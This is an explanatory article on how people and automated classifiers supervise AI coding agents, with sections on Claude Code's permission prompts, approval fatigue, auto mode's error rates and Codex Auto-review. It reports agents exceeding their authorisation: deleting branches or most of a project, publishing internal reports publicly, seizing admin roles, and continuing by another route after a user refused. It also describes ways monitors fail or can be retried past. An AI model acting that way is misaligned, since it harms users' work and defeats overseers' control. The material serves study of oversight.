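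The timing experiment counts actions rather than minutes, so a question it treats as early could still be answered too late. Suppose an agent takes ten seconds per action and asks about the goal after its first one. Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to reply at a workstation, and in that time the agent could take 30 more actions. The longest tasks in MCP-Atlas take about 20, so the agent could finish before the reply arrived. It has to either wait or find something to do that doesn't depend on the reply, and none of these tests measures how well it makes that choice.

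Wrong answers would also change the results a good deal. If a person answers each of four questions correctly 90% of the time, all four answers are right in only 66% of tasks. An agent that found every blocker in HiL-Bench would then fail about a third of the tasks because of wrong answers. The benchmark's annotators made sure that every blocker has exactly one correct resolution. Real principals often haven't decided what counts as a quick pit stop, and may pick a number just to get rid of the question.

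A simulated user also never gets tired of questions. Ask-F1 lowers the score for irrelevant questions but not for relevant ones, however many the agent asks. A person may welcome four good questions per task from one agent but find that too many when ten agents are asking.

In other ways, people are more helpful than the simulations. HiL-Bench's simulated human rejects broad questions and reveals one fact at a time, while a colleague who hears a confused question often works out what the agent has misunderstood. People also volunteer information, including constraints that the agent had no reason to ask about. If an agent in the scheduling task asked which validation packet to use, a person might well reply that it shouldn't open any of them, because they contain passwords.

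## How often people approve a coding agent's requests without checking

The simulated users in those tests read every question before answering, but a person supervising a coding agent can approve a request without reading it. Usage logs show the approval but not whether the person read the request. Most of the evidence on what people do concerns Claude Code, and much of it comes from Claude Code's maker, Anthropic.

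### The original prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, use the network or run a command in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company relied on its users being developers, who could read shell commands and knew which ones delete files.

In an example from Anthropic's current documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command "npm test" and a question about whether to proceed. The user can agree once, agree and skip the prompt for similar commands, or refuse. Permission saved for a shell command is permanent within the project, while permission to edit files ends with the session. The agent stops if the user refuses without a comment, but if they add one, it treats the comment as the reason for the refusal and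 continues the task.

Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The company then added a sandbox in which the agent could change files in the project folder without asking but had no network access by default. This cut approval prompts by 84%.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in spring 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97% by August. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

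Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and careful users would approve nearly all of those too. If one request in 200 is dangerous, someone who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99.5%, and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. Both rates are above 97%, so users in this example must also be refusing harmless requests, perhaps because a command is pointless or they prefer another approach. Such refusals could even make up the whole 3%, in which case users would be stopping nothing dangerous.

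Nobody has published the share of requests that are dangerous. As a rough guide, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic judged 0.8% of nearly a million actions to be irreversible. The actions came from agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Many were actions that Claude Code would never ask about, so the irreversible share among the requests it does make may be higher.

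The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that people became less careful, but it may also mean that newer models proposed fewer commands that anyone would object to.

The figure for plans shows that users don't approve everything they see. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more closely than prompts, because a plan contains more to object to. If users objected to each step only 3% of the time, they would still reject 39% of plans with 16 independent steps. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes before the work starts.

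Approval rates also leave out the prompts that people have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can delete files with a Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

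### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to see whether people would stop a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

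Anthropic compared the testers with its automatic check, a separate model that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
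| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A harness that required approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, possibly because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through.

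The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. The testers' decline is what one would expect from the experiments on habituation to browser and phone warnings, and it is proportionally larger than the decline among students installing phone apps.

Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The students in the phone experiment did far better at the start, probably in part because they knew which permissions to refuse. Anthropic's testers had no such list and didn't know the test was about refusing. If that explains the difference, telling people what to look for could help more than giving them a rest.

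### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own code, and they lost nothing if a command destroyed it. A developer whose own project is at risk would probably catch more of the dangerous commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real ones are less obvious, such as a request to run a harmful setup script.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automatic check the default for most individual and team plans. It didn't list the commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and the check refused. The number of harmless commands refused matters because a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%.

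The decline from 17% to 5% needs particular caution. Anthropic has not said whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been those who worked fastest and read least, and they might also have missed it at the start. That group was also fairly small. Given the overall average of 13.6%, it included at most about 300 testers, assuming that the groups in between had refusal rates between 5% and 17%. The 5% would then represent at most about 15 refusals.

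Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users did have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

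The difference is consistent with the experiment's result, but users chose their own settings and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### When a shorter list is safer

If the number of prompts does cause the decline, a harness could make people safer by showing them fewer, even if it sometimes leaves out the dangerous one. Suppose a session produces 100 requests and the dangerous one comes near the end. A user who sees all 100 has a 5% chance of catching it. A user who sees only ten stays at 17%, but can catch the dangerous request only if it is among the ten. If q is the chance that the list includes it, the short list is better when

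q × 17% > 5%

which means that q must be above about 29%. Ten requests chosen at random would include the dangerous one 10% of the time, for a catch rate of 1.7%, so cutting prompts blindly makes things worse. A list that included it half the time would give 8.5%.

How often the short list must include the dangerous request to beat showing the user everything depends on when that request comes. If it is equally likely to come at any of the points where it appeared in Anthropic's study, a user who sees every request catches it 13.6% of the time, and the short list must include it more than 80% of the time for its user to do better.

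Even with a perfect list, the user misses five in six dangerous requests. For the earlier $500 ticket with a 2% chance of being unwanted, a catch rate of 17% saves an average of $1.70 per prompt, slightly more than the $1 cost of the interruption. If the catch rate is 5%, the prompt saves only 50 cents and isn't worth showing.

### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* offers evidence from outside Anthropic. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

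| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

The respondents were describing their own habits, and their answers aren't quite consistent. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were also volunteers, some from online communities about AI agents, and may have stronger views on permissions than most users. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that the true share who grow careless is probably higher than the share who admit to it.

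One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

The answers about writing and deleting suggest a more favourable reading of the 97% approval rate. A user might approve a hundred requests to run tests without checking them, yet still check the one that deletes a folder. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, but the approval rate would be just as high.

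Anthropic's experiment is evidence against this, because its testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. But the testers were working in an environment built for the study, and 82.2% of the survey respondents said they are more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have reasoned that nothing there was worth protecting. The survey is therefore a reason to think that 13.6% is too low for people working on live systems, though it doesn't measure by how much.

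*Let the Agent Do It?* also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some could write policies in advance, but they set most of them to "ask", which postponed the decisions until the agent was running. These policies blocked less overreach than either having people approve each action or leaving the review to a model, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

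Even after a user refuses a request, the agent may still do what the user wanted to prevent. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected those refusals. A catch rate counts every refusal as a success, but a plain "no" leaves it unclear whether the user means "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any means".

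### Damage without a prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of cases that went wrong. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, cover 13 harnesses and come mostly from software projects' bug trackers. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They classed 158 as confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

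The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, typically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't show enough to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

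Switching prompts off therefore accounts for more of these reports than approving a confusing prompt does. But leaving the prompts on might not have prevented the damage, since the same users could have approved the same commands. The study has no category for people who saw a clear prompt and agreed without reading it. People who lost files that way have little reason to say so in a public bug report, so we can't tell from the reports how common it is.

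They do support the argument by Trębacz and colleagues that too many prompts drive people to turn their protections off.

### Whether supervision wears away skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who leave programming to an agent get less practice and so become worse at noticing when the agent's work is wrong. This loss is slower than habituation, and a night's sleep wouldn't reverse it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the better an automatic system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

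Mitchell and colleagues add that if a developer treats approval as a sign of success and trains an agent on it, the agent could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. If people missed dangerous commands as often as they did in Anthropic's experiment, 86% of those commands would enter the training data as successes. Mitchell and colleagues present this effect on training as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

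This position paper presents no new data. Its evidence of lost skill comes from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, including one in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. These studies don't show that a programmer who supervises an agent for a year gets worse at spotting a bad command. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require following the same programmers over many months.

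Their proposed remedies include having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, moving people between supervised and unaided work, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A missed error could prompt a break or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was a single test of this kind. A company could avoid the experiment's main weaknesses by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands at random moments among its own developers' prompts, because the developers would be working on their own code. With 100 planted commands, the company could measure a catch rate near 14% to within about seven percentage points. Regular planted errors would also give people a reason to read the requests, since dangerous-looking ones would be less rare. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers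 could use the results to judge staff.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, but an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow its plan of many steps while it runs.

### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic's usage data from early 2026 suggest that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

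This is a fair objection to treating every skipped prompt as neglect, since a user who watches the whole task may understand it better than one who answers a string of separate requests. But some of the increase in interruptions could be replacing refusals, because someone who has turned prompts off can stop a bad action only by interrupting. The most experienced users are also unusual, and may have worked this way from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

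The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm, although "doing too much" might include overreach. So neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate measures how often users catch harmful actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

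Inside Anthropic, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the drop may mean that less was going wrong.

By May 2026 Anthropic was more cautious about monitoring. It called monitoring fallible too, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent has gone off course, and that gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands. In the practitioner survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, but 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring and 52.3% check the result at the end. A final check works well for code changes, which a developer can undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a password to someone else.

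## A classifier that decides which actions need approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, instead of the user, decides whether to approve a risky action just before it runs. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview on its Team plan, and on 14 August made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is still the starting mode for scripted runs and for organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for US health-privacy law.

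The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is the automatic check that caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did.

### One command, step by step

In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. Programmers keep local branches on their own computers and remote branches on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic gives this incident as an example of what auto mode should block.

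In auto mode, the harness first applies fixed rules. The agent can read and search the project's files without review. It can also edit them, because version control lets the user inspect and undo the edits. Users can exempt other commands from review, such as the one that runs their tests, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run every Python script.

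Deleting a remote branch fits none of these exemptions, so the harness sends the command to the classifier along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands. The harness leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out what the earlier commands returned, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file.

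The classifier first makes a quick decision without reasoning, under instructions that favour blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. If not, the classifier gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second decision is final. Here it should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the loss could be permanent, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

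The session continues after a block. The harness sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the decision. The agent could, for example, list the branches that look out of date and ask the user which ones to delete. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary approval prompts again. In March, an unattended run ended at that point because there was nobody to prompt. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

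### Error rates in March

A classifier can block a harmless action, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and false negatives on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
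|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review cleared about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms, but it let through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions.

The classifier missed nine of the 52 overreaching actions (17%), which is very little data to base a rate on. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5, which may do better.

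Even though the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks could be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreaching. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten overreaching ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be unnecessary. A person who got 48 prompts might well start approving them by reflex. Under auto mode, the agent handles the blocks instead, and it usually has to retry only once after a mistaken one.

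Retries also give an agent more chances to get a dangerous command approved. If each variation of the command had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises a danger once will probably recognise it again, but the added risk is still a good reason to limit how often an agent can try.

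### When a vague request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it could take "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server and can erase a colleague's work. The user had only asked the agent to tidy a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The classifier could also take approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

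In its current documentation, Anthropic says that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, and some rules, such as the one against sending private data outside the organisation, hold whatever the user says. A clear rule may not be enough, though, because the March classifier also had instructions not to treat a request to clean up branches as permission for a mass deletion and still made this kind of mistake.

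Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes it would otherwise allow. But it looks for that message in the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long session. Yue thinks this happened with OpenClaw. Condensing doesn't affect rules in the settings file.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this kind of vagueness. They wrote 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, and placed targets the user had authorised next to very similar ones the user hadn't. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond its permission, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%). In the branch tasks it allowed 17 of 22.

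The classifier was more likely to stop a command that deleted several remote branches at once than one that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else. Anthropic's example, a mass deletion on a shared server, is therefore one of the easier cases to catch.

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from the test's design. In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode never reviews. The test kept its lists of jobs and of stored files in the project, and an agent that couldn't find the proper command edited the list directly. Many real projects don't keep such important information in ordinary files, although some do. Among the actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

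Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately filled the test with borderline cases. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But they do suggest that the classifier is bad at telling who owns a branch, whereas a user might recognise a colleague's name at once. One likely reason is that the classifier isn't given the output of the command that listed the branches.

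### Harm that the command doesn't show

Some commands are dangerous only because of the code they run. Programmers use "make clean && make" to delete temporary files and rebuild a program, but a file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "clean" deletes the source code and the project's history. The classifier can check the file's contents if the agent wrote it during the session, but if the file came with the project, the classifier can check only the command, which looks harmless.

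Wu and colleagues propose a system called Caper, which runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives a model a short report of what happened, including which files changed and whether the command tried to connect to the internet. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. The researchers tested Caper on 682 varied tasks and on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage. The table shows how often tasks ended in harm.

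| | Varied tasks | Hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so these rates describe auto mode's design better than the product customers use. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which may explain some of the gap between the first two rows. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is fairer because both used the same harness, agent and reviewing model.

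Caper also blocked only 2% of a matching set of tasks in which the tool was harmless. Reading the command more strictly can't separate the two sets, since the command is identical in both.

But a rehearsal helps only if someone can undo its effects. The web request that deleted PocketOS's database would have failed to connect in Caper's sandbox, and the reviewing model would have had to guess what the request was for. If the sandbox had allowed network access, the rehearsal would have deleted the data.

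### What auto mode stopped, and what it may prevent

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips during training runs. In the third, a user asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In each case Claude then found a safer approach or checked with the user.

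The three cases show that the classifier can stop serious mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't say how many similar actions it let through.

Anthropic tried to measure the overall effect by comparing flagged sessions. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and there is some evidence that they choose manual approval for riskier work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is better at preventing it.

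The safety systems may also flag a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other, which would distort the comparison. For example, each mode might have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for example, blocked attempts set off the flag.

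The comparison may also be biased against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode, so a session may contain more actions and more opportunities for harm. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of sessions. Until then, the comparison is weak evidence in auto mode's favour.

### OpenAI's version for Codex

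OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It handles only Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who answers those requests, but not the sandbox's limits.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, network use and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
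| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session, then the user gets prompts | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

In OpenAI's illustrative sample, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that needed approval and denied the other seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in a test. That figure isn't comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

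OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what information to give the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer can see the list of branches and who owns them, and it occasionally runs a read-only check. But it also reads text that an attacker may have planted and messages in which the agent justifies its actions. Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, and the classifier did worse on the overreach test.

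Auto-review also depends heavily on where the sandbox ends. Wu and colleagues left auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happened inside the workspace, where Codex doesn't ask for approval. An agent could delete a week of unsaved work there without triggering a review. In auto mode, a shell command that might discard unsaved work normally goes to the classifier, and the harness first checks whether any exists.

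### Objections to automatic approval

An agent and a reviewer from the same company may make the same mistakes. If both take "clean up" as permission to delete remote branches, the reviewer is unlikely to stop the agent from deleting them. Anthropic's 17% partly reflects shared mistakes, because Claude models had attempted all 52 actions, but it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

A reviewer from another company might catch some of them, but not when it lacks the facts. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, and the classifier still let most of the hidden damage through. In Anthropic's study, human testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

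Users of auto mode also know less about what their agents have done. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 pm and finding three pull requests in the morning. A pull request shows the changed code, but not whether the agent used a credential it shouldn't have. Claude Code keeps a list of blocked actions, but it leaves out the ones the classifier missed. People who approve prompts by reflex don't learn much from them either. A log of important actions would serve both groups better than prompts or no notice at all.

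Auto mode may also make the agent less likely to ask what the user wants. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request or saved instructions explicitly rely on them. The classifier can block a deletion, but it can't show the agent which branches the user meant. Agents in HiL-Bench already asked too few questions, so discouraging questions seems a bad default for vague requests, even if it suits well-specified ones.

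Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. But it also hired outside firms to attack auto mode, and they found weaknesses that it then reduced. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

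The independent studies report less favorable results, though both concentrate on hard cases. Ji and colleagues found that a model completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, up from 29.7% when the same model ran without any approval.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is sensible, and it is easier to follow when those changes are the only ones that prompt the user. But an agent can reach production without the user expecting it, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS.

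Users can tell the harness to ask about certain commands even in auto mode. A platform manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. But for shell commands, these rules match the text, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push if the agent names the project folder before "push". A company that needs stronger protection can use its own script to inspect the whole command, or keep production credentials where the agent can't reach them.

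## One person answering several agents

A classifier can approve a command, but it can't tell an agent what its principal wants, so the agent still has to ask a person, who may have several agents running. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues describe two Codex agents that stop at the same moment with questions for the same person. One is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each business day. The other is writing an online checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The agent whose question the person answers second waits longer.

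Most people don't yet have to answer several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted how many Codex agents people had working at the same time during one week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one, and most of the rest peaked at two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more at some point. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no usage limits, so their figures show heavy use rather than typical use.

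Anthropic's staff also work this way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and calls human attention the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. That time wasn't necessarily wasted, since the figure may include agents that had finished their work and were waiting for another assignment. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

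### When to stop searching and ask

In the model by Wang and colleagues, each agent lacks one fact that its task requires. In each period, an agent can search its records for the fact or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, which takes none of the agent's time. The person is available in random periods and answers at most one question per period. A central controller makes every choice to keep down the total penalty for delays, searches, notifications and answers.

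A failed search is evidence that the fact isn't in the records at all. Let m be the chance that it is there, and f the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failures,

chance that the next search succeeds = m × f × (1 − f)^k / (1 − m + m × (1 − f)^k)

The top line is the chance that the fact is there, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The bottom line is the chance of k failures in a row, whether because the fact is missing or because the agent overlooked it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the business-day time zone appears somewhere in the project, and a 50% chance that a search finds it if so:

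| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next one succeeds | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Suppose a period of delay costs $1, an answer takes $1 of the person's time, and a search costs 10 cents. If the person is available in half of the periods, the average wait is two periods, so getting the fact from the person costs $3. An agent that has already asked should keep searching while the person is away, as long as the search's chance of success times $3 is more than 10 cents. With the chances above, a search is worth 13 cents after four failures and 7 cents after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure and wait for the answer.

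When the agent should ask depends on what the notification costs. At $1.50 it should ask at once, because it can keep searching after it asks. At $3 it should ask after one failed search, at $8 after three, and at $60 after six. At $60, even the sixth search is worthwhile, because if it finds the fact, the agent doesn't need to send the notification.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

One might expect an agent with other work to put off its question, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be right. Take a fact that has a 50% chance of being on record, a search that always finds it if it is there, and a notification that costs $1, with the other costs as before. These are the expected totals:

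| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with nothing else to do | $3.10 | $3.30 |
| Agent with one period of other work | $3.60 | $3.55 |

An idle agent loses no work by searching. A busy agent has to set its work aside to search, whereas the person can answer while the agent gets on with it. The agent on the sales report should therefore ask about the time zone and go on designing the charts. (Early answers also prevent rework, as the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues found, but this model leaves that benefit out.)

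The saving here is only 5 cents, because finishing the task sooner and with fewer searches is worth 80 cents but takes another 75 cents' worth of the person's attention. If the notification really costs more than $1.10, searching first is better again. The direction of the effect seems fairly general, though. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined.

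Asking at once is the better choice in this example only because the agent can withdraw its question. While the person is away, the agent searches, and it withdraws the question if it finds the time zone in an old test file. Some interfaces don't allow this, and an agent that asks has to stop searching. With such an interface, the agent in this example should search first. A question left in the queue after the agent has found the answer also wastes the person's time while the checkout agent waits.

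Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting tested, but in 19% to 40% of those settings it increased the number of questions people answered. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge how well it uses someone's time.

### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that no urgency score calculated from each task alone can always identify which question in a queue to answer first. Their counterexample has three agents with no other work, a person who is always available, and searches that immediately show whether the fact is on record.

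| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the fact is on record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If C is also waiting, starting with B is better, at 7.36 rather than 7.65. The order changes because A will probably find its own answer, while B and C almost certainly need the person. Starting with A is likely to leave both B and C in the queue, whereas starting with B gives A a 75% chance of finding its answer in the meantime, which would leave the next period free for C.

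A controller could in principle work out the best plan for the whole group, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy, or PCP, solves small problems instead. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task with a person to itself, then of each pair of tasks sharing one person, and takes the difference:

delay that two tasks cause each other = cost of the pair sharing a person − cost of each with its own person

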